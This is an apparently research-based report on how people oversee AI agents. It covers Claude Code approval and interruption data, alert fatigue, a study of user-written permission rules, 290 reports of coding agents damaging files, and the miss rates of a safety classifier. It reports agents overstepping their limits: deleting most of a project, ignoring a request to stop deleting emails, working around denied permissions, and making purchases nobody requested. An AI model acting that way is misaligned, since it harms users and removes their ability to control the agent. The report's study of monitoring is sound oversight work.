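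The experienced users in this comparison were unusually active. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its results in mid-February had averaged about five a day or more. Many of the new users probably never became so active. Some of the rise in auto-approval may therefore reflect who keeps using the product rather than a change in anyone's habits. Inertia may also explain some of the low starting figure, because manual mode was the default and newcomers may not have found the switch yet.

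On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. When the researchers checked a sample of Claude's classifications by hand, those that found no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes classified a call as having human involvement when it had none. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper limit, although some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

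Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the API calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and each edit counts as a call. The irreversible share would probably be much higher for an agent like Ruth's, which mostly buys things and sends emails she cannot unsend, such as a message to a removal firm.

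### Do users give up oversight or change how they do it?

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. A more worrying possibility is that many of them have stopped checking, and that their extra interruptions have little to do with safety.

The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's view, since someone who has walked away from the computer cannot interrupt. But the people who auto-approve may not be the people who interrupt. Suppose that 40% of experienced users' turns run on auto-approve. If users interrupt 15% of those turns and 5% of the others, the average is 9%. The average is also 9% if they never interrupt an auto-approved turn and interrupt 15% of the others. The same average is therefore consistent with auto-approvers being vigilant or absent. To find out which, researchers would have to compare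 interruption rates within auto-approved sessions.

Even if auto-approvers interrupt more, they may not be correcting the agent more. In Manual mode, users can refuse an action at the prompt, but on auto-approve they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Some of the increase from 5% to 9% may therefore come from users interrupting where they would previously have refused. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

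Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), then because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. These users were paying attention, but mostly to the progress of the work. Some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous action, though the categories do not show how many.

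Two other findings fit a decline in oversight better. On the API, 87% of calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones, where a mistake is probably harder to spot. Anthropic's employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

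Overall, the figures are good evidence that many experienced users keep watching, and weak evidence that the ones who auto-approve do.

Either way, these people are present and working. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and even in January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. A programmer who auto-approves usually sees the result within a minute and can run the code to test it. Ruth's agent writes to people while she is at work or asleep, and she can't interrupt a message she doesn't know about. So even if programmers have moved from approving to intervening, she can't just do the same.

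All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells the agent and used its own model for much of the classifying. Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the company's questions rather than those of outside researchers. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of its usage data.

### When the agent stops to ask

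An agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of stops and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%.

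An agent's own questions could help an inattentive user, because they reach her even if she never thinks about oversight. The agent also asks when it has some reason for doubt, whereas a fixed rule triggers the same prompt every time the agent runs a routine command. But an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as plan mode may affect how often it stops to ask.

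The February figures may also overstate how often Claude asks clarifying questions today. Auto mode, now the default, nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions explicitly call for it.

### What a 93% approval rate cannot show

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

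Like the override rates in hospitals, neither number measures how many decisions were mistakes, because that requires knowing which actions were harmful. Suppose five of every 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. A careful user might refuse four of those five, along with 66 harmless actions she didn't want. A careless user might refuse 70 harmless actions and approve all five harmful ones. Both would have accepted 93% of their prompts.

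The approval rate also leaves out actions that didn't produce a prompt. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some type of command, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. If the least patient users have turned off their prompts, the remaining approvals come disproportionately from people who still want to be asked.

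Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language, so users may read them more carefully. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one, so much of the gap may be unrelated to risk.

Anthropic has since measured mistakes more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

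The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue would produce this drop, which is more direct evidence of fatigue than the approval rate is. But the drop may overstate fatigue if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The overall result probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers had no files to lose and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Even so, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so an approval prompt alone is poor protection for someone who has already seen dozens that day.

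### Fatigue, habit and deadlines

Some programmers report the same decline in their own attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

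People paid less attention because of habit, the number of prompts and time pressure. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. A developer with three hours left to deliver some work described reading nothing, testing whether the result ran and shipping it. Attention can also recover, and one interviewee became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

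These answers are also relevant to the two readings of Anthropic's data. Of the 107 respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 40.2% said they sometimes let it run with little active monitoring. Those shares total more than 100%, so at least ten people do both. A person may watch closely when the work is risky and hardly at all when it is routine. Important or risky work makes 70.1% pay more attention, by their own account, which is more encouraging than the weak response to stakes among Medicare members, although the programmers were describing risks they had noticed.

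People are unreliable judges of their own attention, and Salerno and colleagues think 33.6% is probably too low. They recruited participants through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference, because someone who clicks "allow" 50 times may be tired or in a hurry. Two of the research designs that Michael and Roesner examined have this flaw. Ruth's "always allow" settings came from weeks of such clicks, so they are weak evidence of what she wants her agent to do in December.

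Many of these practitioners would not have granted Ruth's permissions to a coding agent, since 58.9% said they would never give one access to email or other personal information. They may see less need for that access because a coding agent can fix a bug without reading email, whereas an email assistant can't do its job without it.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could cause such harm. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, and 97 of them involve Claude Code. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand and used an agent to label the full set, then reviewed its output.

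Failures of user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 the user had auto-approved the agent's actions, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the action would do, with some reports having both problems. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, may look routine even though the script can contain any instructions. A careful reader would not catch the danger there, so fatigue does not explain every mistaken approval.

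The 80 reports do not show that auto-approval is especially dangerous. They make up 28% of the total, and between 20% and 40% of sessions in Anthropic's data ran on auto-approve. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover other products and earlier months, and people mostly report failures they notice and find striking. A proper estimate would need the number of harmful actions per session in each mode.

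A permission can stay in place after the task it was given for. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning off the protection made sense for the original task, much as it made sense for Ruth to let her agent write to removal firms in August.

Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved permanent damage. Of the users whose reactions were known, 83% noticed the harm at once, which gave them a chance to stop the agent but did not restore deleted files.

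### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second AI model, called the classifier. Before Claude acts, the action goes through up to three steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It sets aside any that would let almost any program run, because these would leave the classifier with little to review.
2. It lets through actions that only read files, along with most edits inside the project folder, which programmers can usually inspect and reverse.
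3. The classifier judges everything else by what the action would really do and whether the user authorized it.

For example, an Anthropic employee told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, since the job might have belonged to somebody else. Its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

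The original classifier worked in two stages. A fast first check leaned toward blocking, and a slower second check reconsidered only the actions the first had flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested this system on three sets of actions before launch. The table shows how often it blocked harmless actions or let harmful ones through. "Overreach" means an action that goes beyond what the user asked for.

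| Test set | Actions | Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked by mistake | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach from employees' sessions | 52 | Let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | Let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. If one action in 200 is harmful, as in the earlier example, then in every 1,000 actions the full system would wrongly block about four and miss about one of the five harmful ones.

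The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from actions that agents really attempted, but it is based on about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overreach that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

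In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted a vague request, or the user's approval of a similar action, as permission.

Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%.

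By August, Anthropic had improved the system and its results were better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the vendor had shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped. But these commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the test provides little evidence about unclear cases. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

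Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways, for instance if people chose manual approval for riskier work. Still, the data are hard to reconcile with the idea that manual approval reliably prevents serious harm.

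### After the default changed

Making auto mode the default reversed the effect of inertia, because users who never change the setting used to get a prompt for most actions and now get very few. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code may offer once to switch them. If Anthropic repeated its February study today, the share of sessions without routine prompts would no longer be a good measure of how much people trust the agent, because many users would never have chosen the setting.

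Users can still set limits in auto mode by telling Claude, for example, to wait for a review before publishing anything. The classifier then blocks such actions even if it would normally allow them. But it rereads the limit from the conversation each time, and in a long session Claude Code may condense the conversation and drop the message that set the limit. Users might reasonably believe that the limit still applies. They have to save it as a rule in the settings to make it last.

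## An experiment on rules that everyday users set in advance

A standing rule seems like the obvious remedy for inattention because the user has to decide only once. If Ruth had told her agent in January never to read her private messages, the rule would still apply in December, even if she had forgotten about it.

The rule protects her only if something other than the agent enforces it. Many products store rules as written instructions that the agent interprets, which Wang and colleagues compare to asking the agent to promise to behave. One safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

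*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes that incident and tests rules that the agent could not ignore. The participants were 113 Americans from outside the software industry, who each supervised a simulated agent in August 2026. The session took about 11 minutes and paid $10.

### The same day under three designs

The agent worked through a scripted day of travel, from sorting the inbox to booking a ride to the airport. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the participant's assigned tasks, and seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading recent bank transactions, announcing the trip publicly, buying a $25 lounge pass, and reading private messages.

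Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approval of each action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** An AI model let eight actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. Yan had generated its decisions before the study, so they were the same for everyone.
- **User-written rules.** The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. "Allow" let the action run, "never" blocked it and "ask" produced an approval prompt. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

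### More overreach under the rules

The table shows the results before statistical adjustment.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

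After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The larger gap amounts to about 1.4 more unblocked overreach actions per person. That gap remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the gap with automated review did not. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead under every design.

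Many overreach actions got past the rules because participants had mostly put off the decision until the agent asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions carried out under the rules, a human approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically.

"Ask" was often a sensible choice because the categories were so broad. "Spending money" covered both the $35 airport ride the participant needed and the lounge pass nobody had requested. Someone who chose "never" for all four categories would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also six of the 11 necessary ones.

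Breadth does not explain every "ask", though. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Those who chose "ask" could not know what the agent would propose, and may have wanted to decide once they saw it. Similarly, 22.4% of the programmers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed refused to give blanket permission and wanted an agent to ask each time.

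### One lounge pass

In the evening, the agent proposed to buy the $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve each action got a prompt, as they had for everything else that day, and 11 of 34 (32%) approved the purchase. Under automated review, the model passed the decision to the participant, and 17 of 44 (39%) approved it.

Under the rules, whether the agent bought the pass depended on the participant's setting for spending money. Thirty-one of the 35 participants had chosen "ask", and 19 of those 31 (61%) approved the purchase. The other four had chosen "allow" or "never". Even if all four chose "never", the agent bought the pass for 54% of the group.

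Some participants approved overreach actions of a kind they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants about eight hypothetical cases, including an assistant that buys an optional add-on they had not asked for. Participants with "ask" rules later faced 56 overreach actions that matched a case where they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but an "ask" rule let them do so within minutes.

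Approving overreach is not always a mistake, because Yan defined overreach as going beyond the assigned task, whether or not it causes harm. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate for overreach was 32% when users reviewed each action, 40% with automated review and 61% with rules set in advance, so the gap does not depend on the call.

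### Why the approval rates are only exploratory

The higher approval rate under the rules does not establish that writing rules makes people more willing to approve overreach, mainly because the groups did not answer the same prompts. Everyone using the other designs had to decide on all seven overreach actions, but people who wrote rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Someone determined to refuse could choose "never" and would not be counted in the approval rate. Yan also treats the comparison as exploratory, partly because it was not among the analyses registered before the study.

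Of the 23 rule-writers who saw the agent's request to read private messages, 74% approved it, compared with 35% of people who were asked to approve each action. The other 12 rule-writers didn't see the request because 10 had chosen "never" and two had chosen "allow". Including them, the agent read the messages of 19 of the 35 rule-writers, or 54%. About half of the apparent difference between the groups therefore came from who saw the prompt.

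The 20.1-point gap in blocking doesn't have this problem because it is based on all seven actions for every participant. Yan assigned most people to a design at random. Nineteen of the rule-writers joined later, when Yan was recruiting only for that group, but excluding them widens the gap to 25.0 points. The sample was small, but this is fairly good evidence that the design as a whole gave weaker protection.

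It is unclear which feature of the design was responsible. Alert fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. Writing rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but their ratings do not settle this, because they reported similarly high levels of control under all three designs.

### What one attentive day leaves out

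The participants were paid, present and ready to answer, and their rules were only a few minutes old. Nobody had to remember a rule after six months or change one after moving house. The study therefore shows how attentive people use rules, but not whether rules protect someone who has stopped paying attention. The money and messages were also imaginary, which may have made people approve more readily.

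Rules also have little chance to save time in a single day. Rule-writers spent 13 seconds less than people who approved each action, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use because users write the rules only once. That seems reasonable, provided they don't keep choosing "ask".

Yan assigned the actions in the experiment to categories by hand, which gave rules an advantage they would not have in a real product. A real system has to work out which category each of an agent's tools belongs to. Yan also built a system that uses an AI model to do this, and tested it separately. With a "never" rule in place, it wrongly stopped 4% of the tools that the rule should not have covered and failed to stop 14% of those that it should have, so even a firm rule can leave gaps that the user does not know about.

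### When nobody answers an "ask" rule

When a user has stopped checking on the agent, the effect of an "ask" rule depends on how the agent treats silence. The rule works like "never" if the agent takes silence as a refusal, and like "allow" if it takes silence as consent.

The table, based on Yan's list of actions, shows how many necessary and overreaching actions the agent would complete under each design if the user answered no prompts. The last row is for a user who chose "ask" for all four categories, as 16 of the 35 rule-writers did.

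| Design | Agent waits or refuses | Agent proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 0 of 11 necessary, 0 of 7 overreach | All 18 actions |
| Automated review | 8 of 11 necessary, 0 of 7 overreach | All 18 actions |
| Rules, all "ask" | 5 of 11 necessary, 0 of 7 overreach | All 18 actions |

Automated review does best here because it can approve harmless actions without the user. But its result of zero overreach actions run depends on the reviewer catching all of them. With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic first measured for Claude Code's auto mode, about one of the seven overreach actions on an average day would run.

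**Waiting** keeps the decision open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes major agent platforms as converging on this approach, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. It suits a task that can wait a week, like deleting a duplicate file, but not a 6:00 a.m. airport ride. Waiting also protects the user only until she comes back, when she may find a long queue of prompts and want to clear it quickly. Even without a backlog, Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach that their "ask" rules sent them.

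**Refusing** ends the matter for that request. According to *Exec approvals*, the open-source agent OpenClaw by default blocks a command that needs approval if it cannot reach an approval screen. Users can instead have it run only commands on an approved list, or run everything. In an earlier version of the documentation, a request that nobody answers in time also counts as denied. The "Don't ask" mode in Anthropic's Claude Code refuses without waiting.

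An agent that is denied permission may look for another way to do the same thing. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after he denied several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but carried on with the work. He could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Automatic refusals need the same distinction because nobody is there to notice a workaround.

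**Proceeding** gets the most done but gives an absent user no protection. Yan proposes a mild version for reversible actions, where the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. This could work well for someone at her screen, but if Ruth is asleep, she can't cancel, and the countdown only delays the action.

When Ruth doesn't reply, the safest response is for the agent to refuse any action that would spend money, reveal private information or contact somebody new. This leaves work unfinished, which she will at least notice. She may then switch the rule to "allow" to get the work done, so refusal protects her best when the rule is narrow enough that it rarely blocks something she needs. A later section covers products that provide narrow access by default.

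### Predicting what the user would answer

An agent could estimate how the user would have answered rather than rely on silence. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that predicts whether someone would share a piece of personal data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. The system does not predict decisions about purchases or other actions.

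In the experiment, 203 people saw imagined requests to a personal assistant and could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for that occasion only. The predictor combines a language model, which reads the user's earlier answers and details such as age and attitude to privacy, with a second system that looks for people who made similar choices.

The predictor matched users' answers 85.1% of the time. A system that granted every request would have been right about 69% of the time, the share of answers that were "always share", but all of its mistakes would have been unwanted sharing. Out of 1,000 requests with the same mix of answers, users would grant about 693 and refuse 307. The predictor would wrongly refuse about 103 of the 693 (14.8%) and wrongly share data in about 47 of the 307 (15.2%).

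Its accuracy also varied with the type of data. It was right only 59.1% of the time about payment details, mostly because it refused to share details that users would have shared, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. Among requests related to people's social lives, it granted 23.3% of those that users had refused.

The predictor was 66.9% accurate with no past choices to learn from, and answers to one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Wu and colleagues could reach 94.4% by letting it decide only when it was confident, but that covered just 25.9% of requests. The remaining 74% would go back to the user as prompts, and the system would still need a way to handle any she doesn't answer.

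These figures leave out the hardest cases, because Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. Participants gave one-time answers to more than half of the requests. Like Yan's participants, they often did not want to make a permanent decision.

A predictor can also agree with the user without protecting her. Some requests in the study asked for data that the task did not need. When participants wrongly believed that the data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A predictor that learns from those answers will repeat the mistake and still count as accurate.

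Past approvals may also reflect fatigue rather than preference, as Salerno and colleagues warned. Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking participants about privacy first and warning them with every request to be careful. A product that learned from Ruth's taps would have neither precaution. If she approved 97% of prompts without reading them, a model that always predicted approval would be 97% accurate, and its accuracy would rise if she paid less attention and approved more.

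Yan suggests a more cautious way to use past choices. After Ruth has approved several messages to her dentist, the agent could offer a rule that allows messages to the dentist but still requires approval for new recipients. The rule would take effect only if she confirmed it, so ignoring the offer would give the agent no additional access.

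## How often users will review a long-running agent: an estimate

A rule that Ruth confirmed in January may no longer suit her by December, and she will find out only if she looks at it again or something goes wrong. There is no public data on how often people review the settings of a personal agent. The best available substitute is evidence of how people have monitored similar things, from insurance plans to coding agents.

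### What each case measured

| Case | Who had to check | What prompted them | Rate found | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare drug plan | Members on low incomes | A letter at the start, then little in most months | 16% chose a plan at the start, 45% within five years | Action |
| Subscription | Subscribers | A charge on the monthly statement | λ of 0.18 on average | Attention, inferred from cancellations |
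| Connected apps | Google users | Nothing | 18% review monthly or yearly, 56% rarely, 24% never | Stated habit |
| Hospital drug alerts | Doctors | An alert during an order | 80% to 90% of alerts overridden | Response to a prompt |
| Claude Code | Programmers | An approval prompt | 97% of prompts approved | Response to a prompt |
| Simulated personal agent | Paid participants | An approval prompt | 40% to 67% of overreach prompts approved, depending on the design | Response to a prompt |

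Only the first three cases can give a monthly rate. They concern arrangements that continue while the person does nothing, so we can ask how long people take to reconsider them. In the other three, the system prompted the person to respond, so the results don't show how often people review their settings unprompted. For example, a doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten might check her alert settings every week or never.

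Experiments are also a poor guide to unprompted attention because asking people to make a decision may itself focus their minds on it. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suspect this is why people in laboratory and survey studies pay much more attention when more is at stake, while the Medicare members hardly did. In Yan's experiment, participants also had nothing else to do during the 11-minute simulated day.

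The three usable cases measure different things. People normally act on something less often than they check it, and they probably overstate how often they do either.

### Converting the cases to monthly rates

The subscription study already provides monthly rates. If λ is constant, the share of people who have not made a review after t months is (1 − λ)^t. Setting this equal to one half gives the time by which half of them have made one:

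t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − λ).

At the average λ of 0.18, half of people have reviewed within 3.5 months, and about 9% still have not after 12 months. Einav and colleagues estimate a λ of about 0.04 for the least attentive service. At that rate, half have reviewed within 17 months, and 61% still have not after 12 months.

These rates exclude the first month after sign-up. Most of the services lost far more subscribers after that month than after later ones, so Einav and colleagues treated it as a kind of trial. Agent users may also be more attentive in their first weeks, when the product is new and they are still deciding whether to keep it.

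For Medicare, let a be the chance that a member who is still on her default plan makes an active choice in a given month. The share of new members on the default fell from 84% at the start of coverage to 55% after five years, or 60 months:

0.84 × (1 − a)^60 = 0.55.

So (1 − a)^60 is about 0.655, which makes a about 0.7% a month. At that rate, 92% of the members who began on the default would still be passive a year later, and half would remain passive for more than eight years. The calculation starts from 84% because the other 16% made a choice when Medicare wrote to them about their first plan. Including them would raise the rate to 1.0%, but it would mix responses to a letter with what people do unprompted.

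The 0.7% includes only members who acted, so it misses those who compared the plans and kept their own, or who wanted to leave but thought they weren't allowed to. Dividing it by the share of reviews that end in a change gives the review rate. If that share were 43%, the proportion of Google users who found at least one connected app to remove, the review rate would be 1.6% a month. If only one review in ten led to a change, it would be 7%. The true rate is probably nearer the lower figure, because Medicare assigned these plans at random and a member who compared them would often have found a better one.

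The Medicare data also include a rate lower than 0.7%. Among members whom Medicare moved to a new plan and who didn't opt out at first, about 99% were still in that plan two years later, so roughly 0.04% left each month.

Pension savers were more active. About half of those who stayed five years changed their contribution rate at least twice after the fourth month, which is what a constant 3% chance of a change each month would produce.

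Estimating λ from the survey of Google users takes more guesswork. Suppose that everyone who told Balash and colleagues they reviewed their apps monthly or yearly does so at least once a year, and that "rarely" means once every two years on average. About 41% of all respondents would then look within a year, which corresponds to a constant λ of 4.2%. If "rarely" means once every ten years, only 24% would look, which corresponds to a λ of 2.2%. People gave similar answers about the services they sign in to with their Google account: 16% said they reviewed these monthly or yearly, 58% rarely and 20% never.

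| Case | Monthly rate | Have not done it after a year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, average | 18% | 9% | Attention |
| Subscriptions, least attentive service | 4% | 61% | Attention |
| Connected apps | 2% to 4% | 59% to 76% | Stated habit |
| Pension savers | 3% | 69% | Action |
| New Medicare members | 0.7% | 92% | Action |

Every rate except the subscription average is 4% or less, even the one that comes from people describing their own good habits.

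### Why an average can mislead

Suppose an agent has 100 users, and 20 of them are enthusiasts who each have an 80% chance of reviewing their settings in any month. The other 80 each have a 2.5% chance. In a typical month, 16 enthusiasts and two of the others review their settings, so the average λ is 0.18, the same as for subscriptions.

The company could truthfully announce 18 reviews a month for every 100 users, or 216 a year, even though the same 20 people would make 192 of those 216. The table compares these users with a group in which everyone has the same λ, 0.18.

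| | Everyone at 18% | 20 users at 80%, 80 users at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per month | 18 | 18 |
| Not reviewed after one year | 9% | 59% |
| Not reviewed after two years | 1% | 44% |
| Half have reviewed after | 3.5 months | 19 months |

Users who review their agents often will all have done so at least once within a few months. Their later reviews keep raising the average, even though some users never open the review page. A provider that reports only an average can therefore make oversight look much better than it is for most of its users.

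Real differences between people are probably smaller than the 32-fold gap in the example. In the model that Brot-Goldberg and colleagues fitted to the Medicare data, the gap between attentive and inattentive members was roughly tenfold. Most of the variation came from temporary circumstances, which would give today's inattentive users a better chance of reviewing their agents next year. However, agent users might differ more than Medicare members, since they range from hobbyists who enjoy adjusting settings to people who don't know the settings exist.

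### What is known about agents and chatbots

No company appears to have published how often users of a consumer agent review its permissions, its connected accounts or what it remembers about them. Michael and Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they tested let users edit or revoke earlier permissions, so a lack of controls does not explain the missing figure.

The closest logged data come from Claude Code, and they show people loosening their settings. According to Anthropic, nearly half of command-line users in June 2026 had a rule that allows some type of command, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If the users had stayed the same throughout, about 9% of those without such a rule would have been writing their first one each month. The real figure may be lower, because the share also rises when users without rules leave. In addition,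 62% of users had at some point turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command.

Anthropic gives no matching figure for users who deleted or narrowed a rule. That figure is probably much lower, because each approval prompt reminds a programmer that she could have fewer prompts, but nothing reminds her of a rule once she has written it.

For chatbots, the evidence consists mostly of surveys and interviews. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. Most did not know that companies could train models on their data or that users could opt out, and people can't review a setting they don't know about. The survey dates from the summer of 2024, and awareness may have grown since.

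Even people who know about a control may not use it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 14% of participants who were shown the option to keep their chats out of training had used it in earlier emotional conversations. In a small study of students, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), four opted out of training and five kept the default. Only two switched off the chatbot's memory during a session, each for a single task, and both were unsure what that would do. We can't calculate a monthly rate from either result, because the first covers an unknown period and the second covers only a few hours.

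*From Awareness to Practice*, a survey by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, asked 267 American chatbot users how likely they were to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. About 27% answered "likely" and 14% "very likely". These answers are better read as approval of the idea than as literal predictions, which would have someone who chats every day reviewing her settings many times a month, and that is hard to believe.

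Memory is harder to review than permissions because the user did not create most of it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4% came from an explicit request by the user, such as "remember" or "note that". The search relied on a list of phrases and may have missed requests worded differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same result, with 95% of 7,051 memory updates made automatically. Ruth chose to connect her calendar, but she may not know that her agent has stored a remark about her health, so she has no particular reason to look for it.

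### Will agents get fewer reviews than subscriptions, or more?

Subscribers see a monthly charge that might prompt them to reconsider, but an agent's access has no equivalent. Subscription payments also sometimes fail, and Einav and colleagues cite a study by the Danish competition authority in which subscribers whose payment failed were 70% more likely to cancel. An agent's access to a mailbox usually renews in the background, so Ruth gets no such interruption.

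The subscriber also has a simpler decision. Attention, as λ measures it, means considering whether she still wants the service. Ruth could consider every month whether she still wants her agent, decide each time that she does, and never open the permissions page. This is the main reason to think that 18% is too high for settings reviews.

Invisible harm also makes reviews less likely, because an agent can do excellent work while its permissions are far too broad. Good work may even make people less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of programmers said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times.

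However, people have far more contact with an agent than with an insurance plan. About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Gumusel and colleagues found that daily chatbot users were more likely than others to say they would adjust their settings. Users can also ask the agent in any conversation what it has access to, which takes less effort than finding the right menu.

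People also see an agent's results, and a surprising one could lead them to check the permissions behind it. Of the programmers Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 73.9% review an agent's changes by hand. Adding a new connection may also prompt a review. Ruth opened the permissions page in June to add her work calendar, and she could have looked at the rest of the list then.

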